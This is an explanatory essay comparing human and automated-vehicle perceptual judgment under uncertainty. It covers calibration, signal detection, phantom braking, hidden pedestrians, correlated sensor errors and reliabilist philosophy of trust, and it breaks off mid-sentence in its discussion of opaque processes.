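# Human and Machine Judgment on the Road: How Far to Trust Each Under Uncertainty

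## Judgment, confidence and trust on the road: the basic ideas

Driving depends on perceptual judgment, which means using sensory evidence to decide what is in a scene or what it will do next. For most of the car's history, only people made these judgments. Automated driving systems now make them too, in some cities with nobody at the wheel. Both kinds of driver work from incomplete evidence. A person sees poorly in the dark and looks in one direction at a time, while a machine measures more of its surroundings but can misclassify what it measures. Research on how far to rely on either draws on neuroscience, robotics, statistics and the psychology of trust.

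A car approaches a van at the kerb of a residential street at 50 km/h, at dusk and in rain. A dark upright shape, about as tall as a twelve-year-old, is beside the van's rear bumper. It could be a child about to cross, a wheeled bin or a shadow on wet bodywork. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) describes the driver's task in the same two stages for a person and for a machine. The driver first infers the probable state of the street, now and over the next few seconds, and then chooses an action by weighing the possible outcomes according to how bad each would be.

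### The human driver

The signal from the eye is noisy because cells in the retina add random variation as they turn light into nerve impulses. Visual processing can also lag behind the world by up to 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. As the car advances, the whole image streams past the driver, and the brain has to separate this flow from the movement of the objects themselves. A small shift of the shape against the van may mean that a child is leaning forward or only that the viewing angle has changed, and the driver cannot tell which from the image alone.

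A second glance helps, and people tend to look where they will learn most. Recognition then combines the new evidence with what the driver already expected. Suppose that in streets like this one such shape in five turns out to be a person, which gives odds of 1 to 4. On the second glance the driver sees something like a shoulder, which is four times as likely to be seen when a person is there as when nobody is. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even, so the probability of a person rises from 20% to 50%. A driver who has just passed a school would start with a higher probability and end with a higher one after the same glance. The claim is that perception behaves roughly as if it did this calculation, though drivers don't do it consciously. Cooke and colleagues cite many experiments in which people give more weight to their more precise senses and draw on past experience,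 but most of these concern perception and movement in general rather than driving at dusk.

The brain also predicts what will happen next, to make up for the delay in its senses. A driver who takes the shape for a child will judge whether the child is about to step out. The driver's foot then moves to the brake, but even this movement is imprecise, because the harder a muscle works, the more its force varies.

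### The automated driver

An automated driving system, which does all the driving within set conditions, goes through similar steps with different instruments. Waymo (2024), the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, lists lidar, radar, cameras and external audio receivers among its sensors. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Cameras capture colour and texture, but less well at dusk and in rain.

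Detection comes first. A neural network, a program that acquires its settings from training examples, turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a class and a score. A common way to compute the score is the softmax function, which takes a raw value z for each class and returns

score of class i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If the raw values are 2 for a person, 1 for a bin and 0 for a shadow, the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They add up to one, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they match how often such shapes turn out to be people. Engineers have to test that separately. According to Cooke and colleagues, networks of this kind tend to be overconfident.

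Tracking links detections across frames, so that a likely person in one frame and a likely person in the next are treated as one object with a path and a speed. Prediction extends the path. It has to represent alternative intentions, such as waiting and stepping out, with a probability for each, as well as the variation in position and speed within each alternative. Planning then turns the forecast into steering and braking, and its designers must choose how to treat risk. A planner that assumes the most likely outcome may drive on past the van. One that guards against the worst case may stop short of it, and one that minimises average loss remains exposed to rare events. Caution also has drawbacks. Cooke and colleagues imagine a car that keeps its distance so strictly that it skips every motorway exit on the way to the airport.

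Current systems blur these stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time, and a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets complex scenes. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) outlines how both feed a decoder whose outputs include driving actions and predictions about other road users. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explained the fast component with a case much like the van, saying that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. These are the company's own descriptions, and they establish what the system computes but not how well it does so.

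### Reliability, confidence and calibration

The reliability of a judge, human or machine, is how often the judge is right about a stated kind of case under stated conditions. Suppose a driver judges 100 roadside shapes, getting 76 of 80 right in daylight and 14 of 20 right at dusk in rain. The driver's reliability is 95% in daylight and 70% at dusk in rain, so the overall figure of 90% does not describe either condition.

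Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, define the reliability of an automated system as the probability that it will perform as its designers expect in a defined environment. The definition rightly includes the environment. But it would count a system as reliable if it failed exactly where its designers expected it to fail, and it can't be applied to people, who have no designers. Both people and automated systems can be judged by how often they are right.

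Confidence is the probability that a judge assigns, explicitly or through its actions, to its own judgment being right. A driver who passes a van without slowing down states no probability, but acts as if nearly sure that nobody will step out. Calibration is the match between confidence and how often judgments are right. If a judge is well calibrated, the judgments it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

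A judge can have one of these virtues without the others. In the invented figures below, three drivers each judge the same 100 dusk scenes, and the shape is a person in 20 of them. A miss is a hazard the driver fails to detect, and a false alarm is a report of a hazard that isn't there. A driver can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

| Driver | Judgments and confidence | Right, of 100 | People missed, of 20 |
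|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | "Person" in 18 scenes, "nobody" in 82, always at 99% | 90 | 6 |
| Uninformative | "Nobody" in all 100 scenes, at 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Well informed | "Person" in 20 scenes at 90%, "nobody" in 80 at 97.5% | 96 | 2 |

The overconfident driver expects to be wrong once in a hundred judgments but is wrong once in ten. The uninformative driver is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its 80% accuracy, but it never distinguishes a person from a bin.

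Confidence matters because drivers act on it. Suppose easing off always averts harm but brings a loss of one unit, from delay and risk from the car behind, while driving on past a person brings an average loss of 20 units. Easing off is then the better choice whenever the probability of a person exceeds 1 in 20, or 5%. When the overconfident driver judges that nobody is there, it puts that probability at 1% and drives on, although people are present in 6 of those 82 scenes, about 7%. It loses 18 units by easing off in the other scenes and 120 by driving on past people, 138 in all. The uninformative driver always puts the probability at 20%, so it always eases off and loses 100 units. The well-informed driver loses 60. The overconfident driver therefore does worse than the uninformative one, even though it is right more often. This result depends on the size of the losses. If driving on past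 a person brings an average loss of 10 units instead of 20, the overconfident driver loses 78 units in total and does better than the uninformative one.

Calibration, like reliability, can hide differences between conditions. Cooke and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method that draws bounds around a forecast so that the true outcome falls inside them a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Because that share is an average, it may be lower in some conditions. In the daylight-and-dusk example, a driver who was 90% confident in every judgment would be perfectly calibrated over all 100 shapes but badly overconfident about the 20 at dusk.

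### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Even a driver who has correctly recognised a child beside the van cannot be sure whether the child will step out. This uncertainty is called irreducible, or aleatoric, because it lies in the child's behaviour and no amount of extra training data would remove it.

Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from gaps in the judge's knowledge. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a prediction model trained on British traffic, which keeps to the left, and then used in the Netherlands, where traffic keeps to the right. Dutch data would fill this gap, much as practice helps a British driver newly arrived in the Netherlands. Engineers use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the cases a judge was trained or tested on and the cases it now meets.

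A single score does not show whether uncertainty comes from an ambiguous image or from gaps in training, but comparing several networks can give a hint. If five separately trained networks all give a 0.5 probability that a person is present, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If they return 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that their training did not prepare them for this case. Slowing down helps in both cases, while further training helps only in the second. Whether an image counts as ambiguous also depends on the evidence available, since radar or another second of looking may resolve a shape that is unclear in one camera frame.

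### Who is driving

What it means to rely on a machine depends on how much of the driving it does. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international standard, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a person must watch the road and remain responsible. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the person's role as "You Drive, You Monitor". Under the standard, someone who stops watching is still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car may operate at several levels in a single trip.

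From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. Level 3 still needs a person who is ready to take over on request, and carmakers have recently become less keen on it. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is withdrawing its system from the revised 7 Series, and predicts that Mercedes-Benz will do the same. Level 4 needs no such person, but only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed or approved for. Level 5 would have no such limits.

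In driverless operation, no one in the vehicle is driving or standing by to take over, and the vehicle may be empty. Companies count the miles their vehicles cover without a human driver inside as "rider-only miles". A person elsewhere may still give advice when a vehicle requests it, which is called remote assistance.

The distinction affects what we can learn from the scene at the van. In a Level 2 car, the software may miss the child and the person may brake in time, or the person may have stopped looking because the software has been right all week. Either way, the outcome reflects how the software and the person perform together. In a driverless car, it reflects the performance of the automated system and any remote assistance it receives. A safety record from one arrangement therefore does not apply to the other.

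### Trust and the evidence for it

The most useful definition of trust here comes from psychology. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. In practice, people show this attitude as a willingness to rely on the agent, but Lee and See distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour. A commuter may distrust a driverless taxi but ride in it because the last bus has gone. Another may trust the taxi entirely but be unable to use it because they live outside the area it serves.

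Trust is calibrated when it matches the judge's reliability. Over-trust means relying on a judge more than its reliability warrants, and under-trust means relying on it less. Lee and See also ask how closely trust follows differences in capability. A passenger who feels equally safe at noon on a dry road and in the evening on a wet one may have about the right trust on average but too much when the shape appears beside the van.

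Researchers need an independent measure of reliability to find out whether trust is calibrated, and they do not always have one. Walker and colleagues asked three engineers to rate how reliably an automated Renault Twizy, then in development, would handle nine urban situations. They then put 62 people in a driving simulator and asked how sure they were that the car could cope with each situation. The users' ratings were lower than the engineers' in three situations, including a crosswalk, and higher in two. The differences in the other four were not statistically significant. But the engineers' ratings were the opinions of three people who had to imagine the finished vehicle, so where the ratings differed, either the engineers or the users might have been wrong.

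According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on its performance, the process by which it works and the purpose for which its designers made it. Trust in human drivers has much the same basis. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, compares riding with an old friend who drives well, with a visibly anxious young stranger and in a car controlled by an opaque automated system. A passenger can judge the friend by past trips and the stranger by visible nerves, but the occupant of the automated car has neither kind of clue. The friend's record is weaker evidence than it feels, though, because it may consist of a few hundred uneventful trips, hardly any of them in rain at dusk. A machine's record can cover millions of miles and still come from different roads or better weather than the current trip.

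To compare human and machine judgment directly, researchers often measure a machine's crash rate against that of human drivers, the human benchmark. Others compare the machine's behavior in a particular scene with that of a reference driver, a mathematical model of how a specified human driver, such as an attentive one, would respond. Either comparison can show that one judge did better than the other without showing that it did well enough to rely on. Passengers, pedestrians and regulators need to know what evidence would justify relying on either judge to a given degree, for a given task and under given conditions.

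## Why no driver can judge a complex scene perfectly

Three things limit how well a driver can judge a shape beside a van. The evidence is noisy, so a bin can look like a child. The van hides part of the pavement, so a child may be there unseen. And a child in plain view may not have decided whether to cross. These limits apply to both people and machines, but each calls for a different remedy.

### Noisy evidence

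The standard account of noisy evidence is signal detection theory, which the psychologists David Green and John Swets set out in the 1960s. *Beyond detection rate* presents the theory in its simplest form, where all the evidence lies on a single scale. For a driver, the scale might run from "nothing like a person" to "just like a person". Scenes with nobody in them produce a spread of values around a low average, and scenes with a person produce a spread around a higher one. The two spreads overlap because some bins look more like people than some people do. The driver picks a point on the scale, called the criterion, and treats anything above it as a person. Wherever the criterion lies within the overlap, some people fall below it (misses) and some bins fall above it (false alarms).

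Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If both spreads are bell curves of equal width, then, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, it follows from two observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The well-informed driver in the earlier table caught 18 of 20 people and raised 2 false alarms in 80 empty scenes, which gives a d′ of 3.2. The overconfident driver, with 14 hits and 4 false alarms, has a d′ of 2.2.

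A driver with a d′ of 3 and a criterion midway between the averages for hazardous and empty scenes, 1.5 standard deviations from each, misses about 6.7% of hazards and raises a false alarm in about 6.7% of empty scenes. This is because about 6.7% of a bell curve lies more than 1.5 standard deviations to one side of its average.

Because hazards are rare, most of the driver's alarms will be false. Suppose one look in 1,000 contains a hazard. In 1,000 looks, the driver will raise about 0.93 true alarms and 67 false ones, so only 1.4% of the alarms are true. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about collision-warning devices in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Even a sensitive device with a low false-alarm rate will mostly give false warnings, because collisions are uncommon.

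### The probability at which to brake

Where the criterion should lie depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a hazard is present. Braking for nothing costs C(false alarm), and failing to brake for a hazard costs C(miss), each compared with having done the right thing. The expected cost of braking is then (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of driving on is p × C(miss). Braking is the better choice when the second exceeds the first, which means when

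p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

The earlier threshold of 5% fits this formula, since a false alarm there did one unit of harm and a miss did 19 units more harm than easing off. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A driver who weighs the two errors this way should brake even when 99.8% sure that nobody is there.

At the midway criterion, a hazard and an empty scene are equally likely to produce the evidence, so the probability of a hazard stays at 1 in 1,000, almost exactly the threshold for braking. The driver who produces the 67 false alarms, braking for nothing about 70 times for each justified stop, is making the best possible use of the evidence, given the losses assigned to false alarms and misses. The table counts one unit of loss for each false alarm and 1,000 for each miss, and measures the criterion in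 standard deviations above the average for empty scenes.

| d′ | Criterion | Hazards missed | False alarms in empty scenes | Alarms that are true | Average loss per 1,000 looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.6% | 181 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 134 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 181 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 45 |

Moving the criterion reduces misses only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse. Raising sensitivity (d′) from 3 to 4 reduces both errors and cuts the loss by two thirds, but about 24 in 25 alarms are still false.

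Real driving is easier than this because a driver can usually look more than once and can slow down by degrees. Lifting off the accelerator is less disruptive than an emergency stop, so a lower probability of danger justifies it, and it gives the driver time for another look.

### Needless braking

Drivers call the false alarms of automated systems "phantom braking". In 2022 NHTSA began investigating reports of it in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing in front of them. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), there were 300 reports when the investigation opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case in July 2026, citing the drop in reports and the low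 hazard.

Complaints about phantom braking, in which a car brakes needlessly, rose after Tesla replaced radar and cameras with cameras alone in 2021. Losing a sensor could well have lowered the system's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell obstacles from shadows. But complaints also rose after Tesla announced a recall over phantom braking that year, so publicity may account for part of the increase. Complaints fell after software updates in early 2022, which could have raised sensitivity or simply made the system less willing to brake. If the system became less willing to brake, it would also miss more real hazards, and complaints about phantom braking don't measure those misses.

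Regulators have to consider both errors together. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031 to meet a standard for automatic emergency braking (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests of 2025 models had suggested that current systems can't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. In the same notice, NHTSA asked for data on false braking and its dangers. If carmakers met the standard only by lowering the criterion for braking, their cars would avoid more pedestrians in the tests but also brake unnecessarily more often on the road.

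False alarms are also more dangerous in some vehicles than in others. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* describes truckers' complaints that overpass shadows or guardrails on bends triggered braking. NHTSA has received 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle ahead, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane. Such a stop is more dangerous than a car briefly losing 10 mph, so a truck should require a higher probability of a hazard before braking that hard.

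Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that when a system only warns its driver, an earlier warning leaves more time to respond but is more likely to prove unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the danger passed by itself. People who hear many false warnings start to ignore them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation* cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

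### What nobody can see

Signal detection theory assumes that a hazard produces some evidence, but a child completely hidden behind a van produces none. Eyes, cameras and lidar all need a clear line of sight, so they can at best detect the child quickly once part of the child comes into view.

A car travelling at speed v covers v × t during a delay of t seconds, and then v²/(2a) while braking at a deceleration of a. Suppose a child appears 10 m ahead of a car doing 17 mph, or 7.6 m/s, which can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road. If the driver takes 0.2 seconds to start braking, the car travels 1.5 m before braking and 3.6 m while braking, stopping after about 5 m. If the driver takes a full second, the car needs 7.6 + 3.6 = 11.2 m to stop, so it hits the child at about 10 mph. At 12 mph, even a driver who takes a full second to start braking stops in just over 7 m.

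The two delays are illustrative, and laboratory experiments give a better idea of how fast people respond. The table uses the same formula to find the highest speed from which a car can stop in time.

| Child appears at | No delay | 0.2 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 mph | 17 mph | 9 mph |
| 10 m | 28 mph | 25 mph | 16 mph |
| 20 m | 40 mph | 37 mph | 26 mph |

The car approaching the van at dusk was doing 50 km/h, or 31 mph. If a child stepped out 10 m ahead, even a driver who braked instantly would hit the child, at about 13 mph on a dry road and faster in the rain. Only a lower speed, chosen before the child appeared, could have prevented the collision. When drivers cannot see whether someone is there, they can still slow down in case someone is. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph adds between five and six seconds per 100 m, a small delay beside a row of parked vans but a large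 one if repeated on every street.

By Waymo's account in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), one of its cars in Santa Monica was travelling at about 17 mph when a child came out from behind a tall SUV, and had slowed to just under 6 mph when it hit the child. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova's *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes three earlier Waymo collisions, with a car hidden by a city bus, a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck and a turning car hidden by an SUV. Because the human road users involved didn't avoid these collisions either, Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the situations were hard for both humans and automated cars. That is plausible, but a more cautious driver might still have avoided the collisions.

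Their own method builds the caution into the planning. The software tracks every position and speed that a hidden road user could have, and rules out possibilities as the car sees more of the street, such as when a gap between two vans turns out to be empty. The planner then works out how to proceed if nobody emerges, while ensuring the car can still avoid a collision if somebody does. The car slows only as much as this safeguard requires.

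In simulation, the method avoided collisions without slowing unnecessarily. But Nyberg and colleagues assumed that the car perceives everything in its line of sight perfectly and that hidden road users obey the rules. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar planner that assumes hidden vehicles stay in their lanes, which its designers say makes it less suitable where pedestrians may appear. A child can run out from any gap. To allow for one who steps out only 2 m ahead, a driver who takes one second to react would have to drive at 4 mph. Any guarantee against hidden hazards therefore depends on assumptions about how they might behave, and the most cautious assumptions would slow traffic to about walking pace.

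### A second sensor or a second judge

Engineers often respond to imperfect detection by adding another detector. If two judges each miss 1% of hazards, and their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard only 0.01% of the time. But judges who find the same cases difficult will tend to fail together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give the probability that both miss, for small error rates, as approximately

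ρp + p²,

where p is the miss rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.3, the result is about 0.3%. The second judge still removes more than two thirds of the misses, but the pair misses 30 times as many hazards as independence would suggest.

The van shows how such a correlation can arise. Suppose 0.3% of all hazards are hidden from both judges, and each judge misses another 0.7% through its own errors. Each then misses 1% of hazards, and both miss the hidden 0.3% and almost nothing else. Adding more judges that look from the same place would barely reduce that figure, but a camera on the far side of the van or a message from another car could.

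Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of neural networks that classified small images of handwritten letters, animals and vehicles. Giving the networks different architectures made almost no difference. Training them on separate sets of images lowered the correlation most, though it stayed above 0.5. When both networks were most confident, they made few errors, but those errors coincided almost completely, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The researchers could bring the average correlation down to zero by training networks to make different errors, but the individual networks became less accurate.

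These results come from simple networks and toy images, so they don't establish how correlated the errors of a camera and a radar are on a real car. Different physical sensors should do better. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on this in its testing proposal, which assumes that sensor errors are approximately independent, and argues that some pairs of sensors have uncorrelated errors. The assumption is reasonable for some faults and wrong for others. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), radar can keep measuring distance when direct sunlight blinds a camera. But a software fault may freeze or delay the data before the system combines it, and a calibration error can shift the apparent position of objects while each sensor still seems to be working.

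Sensors that cover the same area may also depend on one another by design. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that a system built to combine three types of sensor probably can't interpret the scene if one type is missing.

Accuracy also depends on how the judges' opinions are combined. With two independent judges, each with a d′ of 3 and a midway criterion, braking whenever either reports a person cuts misses from 6.7% to 0.4% but raises false alarms to 13%. If the system instead adds up the evidence from both before deciding, d′ rises to 4.2 and each error rate falls to 1.7%. A second look by the same judge works the same way if the noise is new each time. That may take a moment, since Gottschalk and colleagues assume that camera frames taken less than a metre apart are highly correlated and that little correlation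 remains after 10 m, a distance the car covers in 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h. But if a bin has the outline of a child, many looks from the same angle will give the same wrong answer.

### People who have not decided

A driver who recognises a child beside the van still faces irreducible uncertainty about whether the child will step out. Nyberg and colleagues note that road users can be uncertain about what they will do next, so there may be no settled intention for the driver to detect. If 2% of children who stand like this step out, the best forecast without further clues is 2%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for slowing down is about 0.1%. The 2% chance is 20 times that, so the driver should slow down even though the child will probably stay put.

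The other person's decision may also depend on the driver's. Cooke and colleagues describe a pedestrian who is wondering whether an approaching car has noticed her and will stop. Slowing early helps her tell, which makes her next move easier to predict. Drivers can't reduce the other two limits in this way, since slowing down doesn't make a bin look less like a child.

| Limit | Better sensors | More data | Caution |
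|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Reduce misses and false alarms together | Improve recognition, except where the image itself is ambiguous | Exchanges misses for false alarms |
| Hidden objects | Help little from the same viewpoint, more from another | Show where people tend to emerge, but not whether one is there now | Leaves room to stop |
| Undecided intentions | Pick up clues such as posture | Make the probabilities more accurate, but leave the choice open | Leaves room for either choice and may influence it |

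A busy scene compounds all of this. A driver who judges each of ten road users correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only about 90% of the time. If each of the ten may either wait or go, there are 1,024 possible combinations, before counting differences in speed and path. Cooke and colleagues use the example of the Shibuya crossing in Tokyo, where crowds cross in several directions at once. A planner's calculation there grows exponentially with the number of people and how far ahead it plans, and an exact answer could take hours, too late to be useful. Any driver who has to act within a second must therefore ignore most of the possible futures.

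## What justifies trusting a judge whose workings cannot be inspected

A passenger can't follow how a driver, human or machine, decides that the shape beside the van is a bin. Most of the steps happen outside a person's awareness, and a neural network does too much arithmetic for anyone to check by hand before the car reaches the van. Philosophers disagree about whether a judgment can deserve belief when nobody can say how it came about. Psychologists have asked the narrower question of when an experienced person's hunches deserve belief.

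### Reliability without reasons

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, a theory called reliabilism. He observed that the ways of forming beliefs that people consider faulty, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He dropped the common assumption that a person with a justified belief can state what justifies it, so the believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or be able to describe it.

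Justification comes in degrees. In Goldman's example, a man believes he has seen a mountain goat. His belief is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards than if he caught a glimpse from far away, because beliefs formed from distant glimpses are wrong more often.

Drivers need more than a high proportion of true beliefs, however. The uninformative driver described earlier was usually right but missed every person, so anyone applying reliabilism to driving has to count misses and false alarms separately. Justifying an action also takes more than justifying a belief. Goldman sets no exact level of reliability for justified belief and accepts that justified beliefs can be false. If a driver should brake at a 0.1% chance that someone is ahead, a driver whose "all clear" is right 99% of the time may be justified in believing it but not in driving on at full speed.

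A good record can also be partly due to luck or other people. Goldman imagines a world in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking becomes reliable. One of his replies is that we should judge a process by how it would perform where nobody has arranged events to suit it. Similarly, a driver who never checks the gaps between parked vans may avoid collisions for years because pedestrians wait and other drivers brake. That record partly reflects other people's care, as does a driverless car's.

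The philosopher Laurence BonJour raised a different objection in 1980. He imagined Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour held that this belief is irrational from Norman's point of view, however reliable its source. A passenger who boards an unknown company's driverless taxi knowing nothing about it is in a similar position, even if the taxi drives very well.

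Goldman's theory has a partial answer. In his example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely but credibly, that almost all his memories of being seven are mistaken, and Jones keeps believing his memories anyway. Goldman concludes that these beliefs are unjustified, even though genuine memory produced them, because Jones would have given them up if he had used his evidence properly. By the same reasoning, a passenger shouldn't ignore a credible safety recall, even one that later proves mistaken. This answer doesn't clearly cover Norman, who has no specific evidence against his power. But passengers and regulators have to choose between drivers, and they can't base that choice on a driver's reliability without evidence of it.

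### Which record counts

That evidence usually comes from a record, and any judgment can be counted in many different records. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman, Smith, who looks out of a window and recognises a maple tree. The process that produced her belief was visual, took place in daytime and relied on the shape of a leaf. But the window is a solid obstruction, and people are generally bad at identifying trees behind solid obstructions. These types of process differ widely in reliability. Until reliabilists say which type matters, their theory cannot be used to decide whether Smith's belief is justified.

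The table shows the same difficulty for a driver, using invented figures. The driver is now approaching the van at night, near a school.

| Judgments included | Number | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All by this driver | 10,000 | 99% |
| By this driver at night | 1,000 | 96% |
| By this driver near a school | 500 | 99% |
| By this driver at night near a school | 5 | 80% |

The last row fits the scene best but contains only five judgments, four of them right, which is compatible with a true reliability anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Narrowing the row further to scenes with the rain and the van would leave no judgments. The broader rows have enough cases but include many easier scenes. *Reliabilist Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws a related distinction between global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, and local reliability, which covers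 situations linked to the one in question.

Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a general principle, to match sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and to avoid relabelling another standard, such as the quality of the evidence, as a process. They find that everyday categories fail, because a hasty glance is enough to establish that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. On the road, a hasty glance may be enough to identify a lorry but not a child. The philosopher William Alston suggested habits of mind, but these also fail, because one judgment may involve several habits or none. Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

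In *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, Michael Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem. A passenger who cites a driver's record as a reason for trust must also explain why that record is the relevant one. In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee (2013) disagrees, arguing that the problem is specific to reliabilism and a few similar views. Even if Conee is right about theories of justified belief, Bishop's point holds for anyone who argues from a track record.

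This difficulty closely resembles what statisticians call the reference class problem. An individual case belongs to several groups with different frequencies, and the data don't determine which frequency to use. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that the problem remains unsolved for any single case but becomes manageable for someone who makes many predictions.

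Suppose two models forecast whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out, and both are right on average at night and near schools. But in one large set of recorded scenes, the first gives a probability of 2% and the second 12%. Engineers can count how often people stepped out in those scenes. If the rate was 7%, both models are off by five percentage points, and at any other rate, one of them is off by more. The engineers can therefore correct a model that is off by at least five points, then look for the next disagreement. Each correction reduces that model's average squared error. Roth and Tolbert show that the process ends after a limited number of rounds, when the two models rarely disagree by much.

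In their example, about 34,000 cases are enough to bring two fairly accurate models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. Five points is far too coarse for a driver who should brake at a probability of 0.1%. By the same formula, bringing the models within 0.1 percentage points on 99.9% of cases would take about 30 billion. Both figures are rough because the formula leaves out constant factors, but they show how quickly the number of cases needed grows as the standard tightens.

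Anyone deciding whether to rely on a driver can still choose a sensible reference class for estimating the driver's error rate. The class should be defined by conditions that are known to change that rate and that the person can recognise in advance, and it should contain enough cases to measure the rate. An automated driving system's operating domain can serve as such a class. Many places apply a cruder version to people by restricting new drivers at night. Neither practice solves the philosophers' reference class problem, since the chosen class may still contain a dangerous combination of conditions that no one has noticed.

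### Processes that nobody can follow

A record can be evidence that a judge is reliable without showing how the judge works. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes and analyses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definitions of opacity. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the elements that bear on whether its result is justified, and essentially opaque if that person, given human limits, could never know them all. Durán and Formanek distinguish between having no access to the steps and having access but too little time to check them all. A programmer who understands the processor's circuits can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody can do so for a large computer simulation or for a neural network that detects pedestrians.

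The computer scientist Julian Newman objects that opacity is a symptom of poor engineering, since well-designed software consists of modules that people can examine and correct separately. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides lower-level details from programmers. Modular design can help engineers tell whether a fault arose in a car's detection software or its planning software. It helps less inside the detector, where the judgment depends on settings that no programmer wrote.

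Durán and Formanek's own answer is computational reliabilism, the view that researchers can be justified in believing the results of a simulation they can't survey, provided it mostly gives trustworthy results. Unlike Goldman, they also expect researchers to give reasons for thinking a method reliable. They name four sources of such reasons and say the approach can extend to other uses of computers for which suitable methods exist.

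The strongest source of trust is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly computes the model its designers intended, and validation compares the program's results with the world. Engineers can verify that a planner calculates stopping distances correctly, but no formula defines what a child looks like, so trust in a detector rests mainly on validation. A second source is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one based on individuals and the other on regional populations and the travel between them. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher. Agreement between neural networks may be weaker evidence, since Gottschalk and colleagues found that networks with different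 architectures still made many of the same errors.

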